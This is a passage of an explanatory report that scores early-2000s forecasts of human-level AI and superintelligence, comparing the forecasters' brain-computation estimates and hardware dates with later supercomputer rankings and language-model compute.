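# How well early-2000s predictions about superintelligence and computing power held up

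## Who made the forecasts and how they are scored here

Between about 1993 and 2008, a small circle of roboticists, philosophers, economists and programmers published forecasts of when machines would match human intelligence and what would happen once machines passed it. Many of them were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome humans' present physical and mental limits. Most estimated how much computing the brain does, projected the fairly steady fall in the price of computing, and used these, along with a few assumptions that got less attention, to calculate a date. As of December 2026, some of the dates have passed and others are only a few years off, so there is a good deal to check.

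### The people and where they met

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, wrote the best-known text, an essay called *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which existing models of the future stop working. He was confident largely because of the trend in computer hardware.

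Much of the discussion took place by email. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, in 1992. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *A history of transhumanist thought* (2005) that the institute's mailing list was perhaps the most important thing it ran, though the quality of postings on such lists varied, "putting it mildly". A searchable copy of the archive, announced in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, holds about 256,000 messages.

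A second list, SL4, opened in February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had split it off from the Extropians. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's scale, which ranks ideas by how startling people find them. According to Nanotechnology Now's summary, level zero is present-day technology, level three includes human-equivalent AI, and level four is the singularity.

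That July, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says its first goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, so at least one of the forecasters was also trying to bring about the event he forecast. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had decided that giving such a machine values compatible with human ones was a problem in itself, and most of the institute's research moved to that problem.

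The circle also had a scholarly journal, the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded in early 1998. Its first paper, published that March, was *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Robin Hanson, an economist who later edited the journal, wrote the second, on what explosive economic growth would require. The journal became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Mark Walker (2001), then its editor, announced the new name by email on 19 July 2001 and wrote four days later that the change was for public relations. The *Journal History* of its present-day successor dates the change to November 2004, but Walker's email is better evidence because it was written at the time.

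Moravec and Ray Kurzweil reached a far wider public with books. Moravec wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and, a decade later, *Robot*. Kurzweil, an inventor, published *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in 1990. He followed it with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes all three as best-sellers. Kurzweil's books share what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that the basic measures of information technology follow predictable, exponential paths, as he puts it in *How My Predictions Are Faring*.

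### What was supposed to arrive

Bostrom gave the clearest definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity among them. The definition does not specify what a superintelligence runs on or whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are much worse than a single brain at many others, such as holding a conversation. A program that beats everyone at chess, or even at mathematics, does not qualify for that reason alone. Human-level AI is a less demanding standard, met by a machine that can do nearly all human mental work as well as a person.

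Not everyone was forecasting this. Vinge's standard, "greater than human intelligence," was looser, and people working very closely with computers could have met it. He also distinguished a merely faster mind from a better one, and doubted that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would ever reach a human insight. Moravec was predicting when the hardware for a humanlike robot would be available. Two forecasts for the same decade may therefore be about different events.

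### Operations, orders of magnitude and Moore's law

An operation is one elementary step in a computer, such as adding two numbers. The early forecasters measured speed in operations per second (ops) and often in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). They counted one instruction as one operation, so 100 million MIPS is 100 trillion (10¹⁴) ops.

Each extra zero multiplies a number by ten, which is one order of magnitude, so 10¹⁷ is a thousand times larger than 10¹⁴, although the two look similar in this notation.

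These units are crude. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student and a regular on the Extropians list, objected in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that a MIPS rating depends heavily on the test program and the chip's design, and may be of little use for comparing two very different systems. He accepted it anyway because he had nothing better and the estimates would only be good to an order of magnitude. Moravec replied that the standard tests usually agreed to within a factor of two. That is a fair answer for comparing computers with each other, but a weaker one for comparing a computer with a brain, which runs no test programs.

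Moore's law began when Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted five points showing the number of components on the most economical chips from 1959 to 1964. He extended the line to 1975, predicting that the number would double every year and reach 65,000. In 1975 he lowered his forecast for later years to a doubling every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes how the industry then adopted the forecast as a target for its engineers, so the prediction partly fulfilled itself.

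Moore counted components, but a forecaster of AI needs to know how much computing speed a given sum of money will buy. The two quantities had risen together for decades. Bostrom noted the difference and proposed using "Moore's law" to mean exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Most of the forecasters used the term in roughly that sense.

The forecasters were less settled on the growth rate of computing power. Moravec put the doubling time at two years after World War II, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months by the late 1990s. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies computing power by about 1,000, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32.

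### The common form of the forecasts

Nearly all the forecasts use the same six parts, though some forecasters left one or two of them unstated.

1. A brain estimate, meaning a figure for the computing speed needed to match what a human brain does. Moravec's 1998 figure was 10¹⁴ ops.
2. A price trend, usually Moore's law in the loose sense.
3. A budget. Moravec thought nobody would tie up a supercomputer to imitate one person, and so waited for the $1,000 machine. Bostrom began with the best supercomputers and allowed up to ten further years for AI researchers to get the same power.
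4. A route to the software. Bostrom's was to copy the brain's principles of learning, which he guessed neuroscience would understand well enough in about fifteen years.
5. A date.
6. An aftermath. Bostrom expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI, because AIs would help to build better AIs.

A simple calculation gives the wait from the brain estimate, the trend and the budget. Let B be the brain estimate, C the speed that the budget buys today, and D the doubling time in years. The wait is D × log₂(B/C), the number of doublings still needed times the length of each.

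In an example with invented numbers, $1 million buys 10¹² ops in 2000, the brain needs 10¹⁵, and computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. The shortfall is a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings, so $1 million buys enough hardware after 15 years, in 2015. If the brain estimate was ten times too low and the brain needs 10¹⁶, the shortfall is a factor of 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings, and the date moves to 2020.

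So a tenfold error amounts to about 3.3 doublings, wherever the calculation starts. That is five years at this pace, a little over three if the doubling time is one year, and between six and seven if it is two. Bostrom noted that raising his own upper estimate for the brain tenfold would add only three to five years. In the peer commentary on Bostrom's paper, Moravec treated a hundredfold gain in computing power as worth about seven years when arguing with Hanson about funding.

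A budget ten times larger also brings the invented date forward by five years. An error in the doubling time can matter much more. If the doubling time is three years instead of 18 months, the 15-year wait becomes 30. A forecaster could therefore be far off on the brain estimate and still come close to the right year, or miss by decades with a perfect brain estimate because the trend slowed. Errors can also cancel, so someone who set both the brain estimate and the budget ten times too low would name the right date for the hardware with two of the three inputs wrong. Because an accurate date is weak evidence of good reasoning, this report scores each part of a forecast separately.

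The calculation also predicts only when the hardware will be available. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that an expert may take the date from Moore's law, but the reader still has to trust the expert's opinion that this much computing power leads to AI.

### The scoring rule

A forecast counts if its author made it publicly between about 1993 and 2008 and it predicts something that can be checked. Earlier and later statements serve only to show how a forecaster's views changed. Kurzweil's 1990 book is too early to count, as are Moravec's first calculations, which he wrote up in 1974 and looked back on in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

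This report scores forecasts of quantities by the ratio between the predicted and actual values. If a forecaster expected 100 units and the actual figure was 400, the forecast was too low by a factor of four. Ratios are more informative than differences here because the quantities span many orders of magnitude. The brain estimate is harder to score because nobody has measured the true value, so the report compares it with later evidence instead.

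Predicted dates are scored by how many years early or late they were. Mechanisms, such as a proposed way of producing the software, are marked as used, partly used or not used, according to what AI developers later did. A forecast whose date has not yet come is marked as open, however likely or unlikely it now looks. Some sentences need two marks. For example, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The first half was right, and the second is open.

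Forecasts are scored here on what the forecaster wrote at the time. Armstrong and colleagues argue that later clarifications are poor evidence of what a prediction meant, because people edit their memories and come to believe they were right all along. They also warn that whoever judges a forecast should avoid hindsight and ask how reasonable the claim was given what was known at the time. A forecast can do well by that standard and still turn out false, or the reverse.

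Bostrom's paper shows why the rule is necessary. Its 1998 abstract outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would exist within the first third of the 21st century. In a March 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that, all things considered, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. The postscript is a separate forecast, and more useful than the original because it includes a number, but that number does not apply retroactively to the 1998 text.

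### A small sample, and an inbred one

The forecasts that people still read are not a fair sample of what people expected, and they probably lean towards early dates and confident authors. Two researchers at MIRI searched the online literature and collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which Armstrong and colleagues count only 95 that gave timelines. The collection leaves out everyone who never published their views. Experts who publish predictions may differ from the mainstream of their fields, though Armstrong and colleagues know of only one data point suggesting this. Those missing may include the skeptics Moravec described in 1998. He wrote that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and thought a few centuries more believable, but he named none of them.

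The forecasters were not independent of one another. Hanson invited 34 people to comment in a 1998 debate on Vinge's essay, described in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The list includes Bostrom, Moravec, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. Kurzweil is the only major forecaster of the period who had no part in the plan. The open discussion ran for two weeks on the Extropians mailing list, where Bostrom's *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998) had publicised Moravec's paper that March. All five people Bostrom thanks by name in his own paper were among Hanson's 34.

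The forecasters also shared some estimates. Vinge relied on Moravec's view of how far off brain-equivalent hardware was, and Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower figure. When several of them agree, they may be repeating one estimate, so counting each as a separate success or failure would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Few of these forecasters gave probabilities. Bostrom's "less than 50%" is a rare exception, and it gives only an upper bound. Vinge's "surprised" could mean a one-in-five chance or one in fifty. Measuring calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of predictions that come true, requires many forecasts with probabilities, and this group left almost none. Readers can work out how far off the forecasts were, but mostly can't tell whether the forecasters were as unsure as they should have been.

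## How much computing power the brain was thought to need

Nobody has measured how much computing a human brain does, so the forecasters had to infer it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) calls the two main ways of doing this the functional method and the mechanistic method. The functional method takes a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computing required for that job to the whole brain. The mechanistic method multiplies the number of parts in the brain by how often each part acts and how many operations each action counts as.

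Moravec used the functional method to estimate the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ operations per second, while Bostrom used the mechanistic method and got 10¹⁷, a thousand times more. Most of that gap comes from the rate at which neurons fire, one of the inputs.

### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it fairly well and roboticists had written programs that did similar work. By his account, it has about 100 million neurons and sends its output to the brain along a million nerve fibres. Each fibre signals a difference in brightness in one patch of the image, either across space (an edge) or over time (motion). That makes a million detections per image, at about ten images a second.

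Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. The rest is multiplication:

- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, Moravec's figure for how many times larger the brain is than the retina = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ ops

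Moravec's estimate allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions per second. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so it describes the hardware needed by someone who already has such programs.

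Moravec offered two checks on his estimate. The first was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It worked through chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to a problem as unnatural as chess, so he took the near-even match as support. But nobody knew the right fraction. A brain estimate of 10¹³ instructions per second would have made it about a third, and 10¹⁶ would have made it about 1/3,000. Someone could have defended either fraction, so the check rules out little except estimates that make the brain less powerful than Deep Blue.

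Moravec's other check used memory. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 10¹⁴ bytes, which matches 10¹⁴ operations per second. Moravec attributed the ratio to customers wanting machines that respond on a human timescale. It is hard to see why a brain would have to follow the same ratio, and he named several kinds of computer that don't.

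### Neurons or volume

Scaling up from the retina is the weakest step in Moravec's estimate. In the peer commentary on his paper, Sandberg objected that the retina is highly optimised, very regular and flat, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might do far more computing. He also thought such different tissues should not be compared by volume. He counted 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons in the brain and 10⁸ in the retina, so the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

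Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ ops might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but Sandberg's own numbers give a lower one. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10¹² to 10¹³ ops.

In his reply, Moravec did not address the slip but defended the use of volume. He argued that evolution can as easily build two small neurons as one twice the size, using the same materials and energy, so natural selection should favour the most computing per unit of volume. A single neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He admitted that relying on the retina could make his figure too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, so its neurons may be packed unusually tightly, which would make the figure too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have that constraint and may have evolved better designs,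 which would make the figure too low.

The argument for scaling by volume is reasonable, but nobody had tested it, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Moravec's paper gives neuron counts of 100 billion for the brain and 100 million for the retina, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given 10¹² ops, a hundredth of the figure he published.

### How Moravec's figure grew

Moravec had scaled by neurons before. In his 2004 account of his own predictions, he says his estimate rose from 10¹² ops in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, and he explains each change.

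The earliest of these estimates, in Moravec's *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), treated each of the brain's 40 billion neurons as a switch that can flip once a millisecond, giving a capacity of 40 trillion bits per second. By the same measure, the PDP-10, the mainframe in his laboratory, managed at most about 10 million bits per second. Moravec put the difference at roughly a factor of a million. A PDP-10 executed about a million instructions per second, so his estimate puts the brain at about 10¹² operations per second.

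The paper also contains an earlier, cruder version of the retina argument. Moravec assumed that human vision applies about a thousand simple operations, such as sharpening edges, to each million-point image, ten times a second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to one image, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He reduced this factor to 100,000 because a computer does not need to apply every operation to every part of the image.

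An unsigned reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), survives in the computer directory of Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. It objects that if Moravec's numbers were right, one PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to process a single picture as fully as a person does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he lacked only computing power, he should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision, though slowly. The commenter doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power.

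Moravec wrote in a 1998 paper that programs that picked objects out of clutter took about an hour on a 10-MIPS machine, and that research careers are too short for experiments much more elaborate than that. Someone developing a program by trial and error has to run it thousands of times, so a machine that takes two days per picture is nearly useless for this work. This is a good argument that fast hardware helps, but it doesn't establish how much hardware is enough.

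By the mid-1980s, Moravec had switched to basing his estimate on the retina. He put its work at a billion ops, scaled up by neuron count, and got 10¹³ for the brain, which implies a brain-to-retina ratio of 10,000. For *Robot* he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and the estimate rose to 10¹⁴. (Carlsmith credits the 10¹⁴ to *Mind Children* in 1988, but Moravec's own history gives 10¹³ for that book.) His figure for the retina stayed the same, so the last tenfold rise came entirely from the change in scaling. Moravec was a careful author, and his estimate still shifted a hundredfold over about 25 years, which is a fair indication of how uncertain any single version was.

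### Bostrom's synapse count

Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through synapses. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second through each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ ops, a difference that hardly matters at this precision. He counted each bit as one operation without defending that choice.

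Bostrom presented this as an upper bound. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because the brain seems to be highly redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower bound because he saw no reason to think the retina was more redundant than the cortex. If anything, he expected the cortex to be more redundant, since evolution has probably had more opportunity to optimise edge detection than abstract thought.

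He also saw a practical obstacle to reaching the low estimate of 10¹⁴, which requires replacing whole thousand-neuron modules with programs that do the same job using less computation. If engineers can learn to write such programs only by first building a complete brain neuron by neuron, the reduction will come too late to help with the first human-level AI.

The figure of 100 signals per second has aged worst of the inputs. Neurons can fire that fast, but Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which they usually average between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Energy use provides stronger evidence. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 would take more than the whole body does. Carlsmith weights this calculation heavily and settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes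 per second.

With that rate and Bostrom's other numbers unchanged, the product falls to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The synapse-based estimate is then 2.5 to 25 times Moravec's, down from 2,500 times. Lennie's calculation was not available to Bostrom in 1998, but several earlier authors had used about 10 spikes per second, so his figure was high even by the standards of the time. He wrote in a note that his other inputs seemed too high rather than too low, but he did not say this about the firing rate.

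### The same recipe in other hands

In his commentary, Sandberg made his own estimate by grouping the cortex's 30 billion cells into about 10⁸ columns of around 100 neurons each, with each column linked to 1% of the others. That gives 10¹⁴ links. At 100 spikes per second and one instruction per spike, the total is 10¹⁶ ops. Moravec was not persuaded because he thought counting switching events was a poor way to measure computation, since what matters is the result and "not the fuss in doing it".

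Kurzweil used a similar method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The calculation, as quoted by Carlsmith, multiplies 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each, giving 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil derived the 200 from the five milliseconds a connection needs to reset, so it is the fastest possible rate, and an average would be far lower. The later book also includes functional estimates, scaled up from simulations of parts of the brain. A simulation of the parts of the auditory system that locate sounds gave 10¹⁴, and one of a patch of cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, gave 10¹⁵. For a simulation detailed enough to reproduce an individual's personality, Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations each time a signal crosses a synapse, and reached 10¹⁹.

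These estimates are less independent than they look. Carlsmith lists about ten synapse counts published between 1989 and 2017, with results from 10¹² to 10¹⁷, and finds that they differ mainly in the synapse numbers and firing rates used. They all share the same approach, so if it is wrong, they are all wrong. Results also vary with the method, even when one person does the estimating. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist interested in nanotechnology, got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ by scaling from the retina, 2 × 10¹⁵ from the energy that spikes use, and 10¹⁶ by counting synapses.

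### Copying the brain in detail

Estimates are much higher for copying the brain's biology as well as its abilities. The Blue Brain project, which a Swiss institute and IBM launched in 2005, aimed to simulate a column of 10,000 realistic neurons in real time on a computer capable of 22.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. In a postscript that year, Bostrom scaled this up to the entire brain and got about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops. That figure corresponds to a brain of 10¹⁰ neurons. With the 10¹¹ neurons he used in his own estimate, the same calculation gives about 2 × 10²⁰ ops.

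Either way, the project was giving each neuron more than 2 billion operations per second, compared with Moravec's figure of a thousand. The researchers had a fast machine and used it to include as much biological detail as they could. Bostrom correctly inferred that success would prove an upper bound on the computing power human intelligence needs.

Three years later, Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a working copy on a computer. Their estimates of the computing power needed range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of averaged populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that tracks single molecules. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces three of the levels in between: 10¹⁸ for a network of simplified spiking neurons, 10²² for the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell, and 10²⁵ for its chemistry as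 well. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, attendees mostly placed the necessary level somewhere between the spiking network and the chemistry. The poll covered only people interested enough in emulation to attend, and it showed little consensus, since those two levels differ by a factor of 10⁷.

| Estimate | Starting point | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | Neurons as switches | 10¹² |
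| Moravec, 1980s | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Links between cortical columns | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapses, as an upper bound | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Synapses | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Hearing and cerebellum | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulation of a personality | 10¹⁹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation, by level of detail | 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ |

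The numbers near the bottom are compatible with Moravec's. He estimated the computing power needed to do a brain's work by any efficient means, while the roadmap estimates what is needed to reproduce a brain's internal processes. A forecaster who expects AI to come from emulation needs the larger figures, but one who expects it to come from ordinary programs or learning systems may need only the smaller ones.

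### What later evidence supports

The most thorough check on these figures is Carlsmith's review, for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He asks how much computing power would be enough, given the right software, to perform any mental task a human brain can. His main estimate starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike to cover the signal and the changes involved in learning, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

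Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ falls inside that range, ten times below the 10¹⁵ mark. Bostrom's range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ also fits, and its upper end matches Carlsmith's. That match is partly luck, because Bostrom reached 10¹⁷ with a firing rate at least 100 times too high, while Carlsmith reaches it with a low firing rate and a generous allowance of 100 FLOP per spike.

The review also consists of estimates, not measurements. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, describes his high and low settings as unprincipled, and suspects that the experts willing to talk to him leaned towards low figures. Some evidence suggests a much higher figure. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial neural network to predict the output of one detailed model of a cortical neuron. Running such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. They acknowledged that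 a smaller network might do the same job, but the result is a reason not to treat 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as an upper limit.

A comparison with computer chips suggests, by contrast, that counting synapses could greatly overstate the brain's useful computing power. The V100, a graphics chip widely used for AI, has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times a second. An engineer who did not understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ it actually delivers. Physics also makes the roadmap's top levels look excessive. Sandberg later calculated, from the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, that a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. A simulation that needs 10⁴³ would use nearly all of them on molecular detail that does no computing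 for the brain.

The direct test would be to build a working model, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had done this even for a very small nervous system. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions. A shortage of computing power did not seem to be the main reason.

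### Setting a language model beside the brain

The forecasters had no machine that could do a broad range of human mental work, so they could not compare its computing needs with their estimates. Large language models now make a rough comparison possible. Such a model produces text in tokens, pieces averaging about three-quarters of an English word. For each token it multiplies inputs by its parameters, the numbers set during training, and adds up the results. One multiplication and one addition make 2 FLOP per parameter, so the inference compute per second is roughly:

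2 × active parameters × tokens per second

The word "active" matters because many models use only some of their parameters for any one token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their strongest models, but some other developers do. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token, which takes 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, one copy needs about 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or about 1/27 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. At the same speed, it needs about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or about two-fifths of Moravec's estimate.

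Fifty tokens a second is also far faster than anyone talks. At about four, roughly the pace of speech, DeepSeek-V3 would need only 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. A model would need a trillion active parameters to reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 50 tokens per second, and a thousand trillion to reach Bostrom's 10¹⁷. The formula leaves out the computation needed to relate each new token to the earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer, so real totals are somewhat higher. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 also needs about 7 × 10¹¹ bytes of memory, 1/150 of what Moravec allowed for the brain.

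These models write essays, translate and program. So a machine can do a lot of work that once needed a human brain, while using less arithmetic per second than even the lowest of the 1998 estimates. Anyone who held that such tasks require 10¹⁷ ops was wrong. This counts in favour of Moravec's approach, which was to estimate the computing power a task needs and ignore how the brain does it.

The comparison can't show that a brain is equivalent to 10¹² or 10¹³ FLOP/s, because brains and language models do different work. A brain also sees, controls a body and keeps learning, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, which takes a great deal of computing power. Moravec wanted hardware for a humanlike robot, and he told Hanson in 1998 that most human intelligence is unconscious and that AI's founders had erred by "skimming off the conscious surface". On his view,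 writing text might use only a small share of the brain's capacity, so it would not be surprising if a model did it with a small share of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Language models also store far more facts than any person knows and make mistakes that few people would, so even their written work has no exact human equivalent.

Carlsmith argues that asking for the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s is a badly posed question, like asking how many bricks a steel bridge equals. A brick bridge across the same river would show how many bricks are enough to cross it, though fewer might do. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 show how much computing power is enough only for the tasks they can do.

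## When machines of that power would exist and what they would cost

Forecasters who had estimated the brain's computing power could predict when the world's fastest computer would match it, or when a machine costing about $1,000 would. These dates are a decade or two apart. A computer first reached Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, and home computers reached it between 2018 and 2025, depending on how one counts. Bostrom's dates for supercomputers held up well. Moravec's date for cheap machines also held, but Kurzweil's were far too early.

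### The fastest supercomputer

Bostrom started from the best machine of December 1997, which he put at 1.5 × 10¹² ops, and assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months. Reaching 10¹⁴ ops takes a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings, which gives early 2004 at the faster pace and early 2007 at the slower one. Bostrom's published range was 2004 to 2008, so he allowed some extra time at the later end.

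He predicted that machines would reach his upper brain estimate between 2015 and 2024. The 10¹⁷ ops in his text would take 16 doublings, which gives 2014 to 2022. His unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷ would take a little over 17, which fits the years he gave, so he seems to have used that figure in the calculation.

These dates are easy to check against the TOP500, a ranking of computers published every June and November. It scores them on Linpack, which tests how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations in double precision (64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits). ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, led the November 1997 list. TOP500's *ASCI Red* lists a measured speed of 1.34 × 10¹² operations per second and a theoretical peak of 1.83 × 10¹², so Bostrom's starting figure was sound.

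IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per second in March 2005, when it ran Linpack at 1.353 × 10¹⁴, according to the announcement *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record* (2005). It ranked first in TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) at a slightly higher speed. Japan's Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in June 2020. Both dates fall within Bostrom's ranges.

| Speed in ops | Forecast | First machine above it on Linpack | Result |
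|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Bostrom, 1998: 2004 to 2008 | BlueGene/L, 2005 | Within range |
| 10¹⁵ | Bostrom, 2000: around 2005 | Roadrunner, 2008 | 3 years late |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 1999: around 2010 | Tianhe-2, 2013 | 3 years late |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom's rounded upper estimate; no separate date | Summit, 2018 | Not scored |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | Bostrom, 1998: 2015 to 2024 | Fugaku, 2020 | Within range |

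Bostrom did worse when he relied on a manufacturer's plans than when he extrapolated from the trend. In August 2000 he noted that IBM was working on Blue Gene, a machine for studying protein folding that would exceed 10¹⁵ ops around 2005, and concluded that hardware was moving "somewhat faster than expected". But BlueGene/L reached only 2.8 × 10¹⁴ in November 2005, a factor of 3.6 short, according to TOP500 (2005). The first machine to exceed 10¹⁵ was Roadrunner, an IBM computer of a different design, in 2008. Bostrom's original method would have given 2007 to 2012 for that speed.

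Kurzweil repeated the Blue Gene plan in his 2001 essay. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had also predicted that supercomputers would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for the brain, around 2010. The fastest computer at the end of 2010 ran at about an eighth of that speed.

The speed of the leading supercomputer grew quickly until about 2013 and has grown much more slowly since. From November 1997 to June 2013 it doubled roughly every 13 months, close to Bostrom's faster assumption. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists the current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second, so speed doubled about every 26 months from June 2013 to June 2026. Bostrom had warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, or after about 2012. That caveat held up very well, though the close match in timing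 was partly luck.

Some of the slowdown may reflect which machines enter the ranking rather than slower progress in computing. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine kept first place in November 2026 on a list with only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking up new hardware. Their owners don't have to enter the ranking. The AI company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Their combined theoretical peak in 64-bit arithmetic is 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than twice LineShine's.

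A machine's score also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A chip can do more calculations per second if each number has fewer bits, and neural networks rarely need the 16 digits that 64-bit numbers provide. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, does 1.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second on the standard test. On a version that allows lower precision for much of the work, it reaches 16.7 × 10¹⁸, about nine times as many, according to ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings*. LineShine gains only 3.6-fold and drops to fourth place. Bostrom never specified a precision, so the 64-bit scores in the table are the strictest reasonable test of his dates.

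### What $1,000 buys

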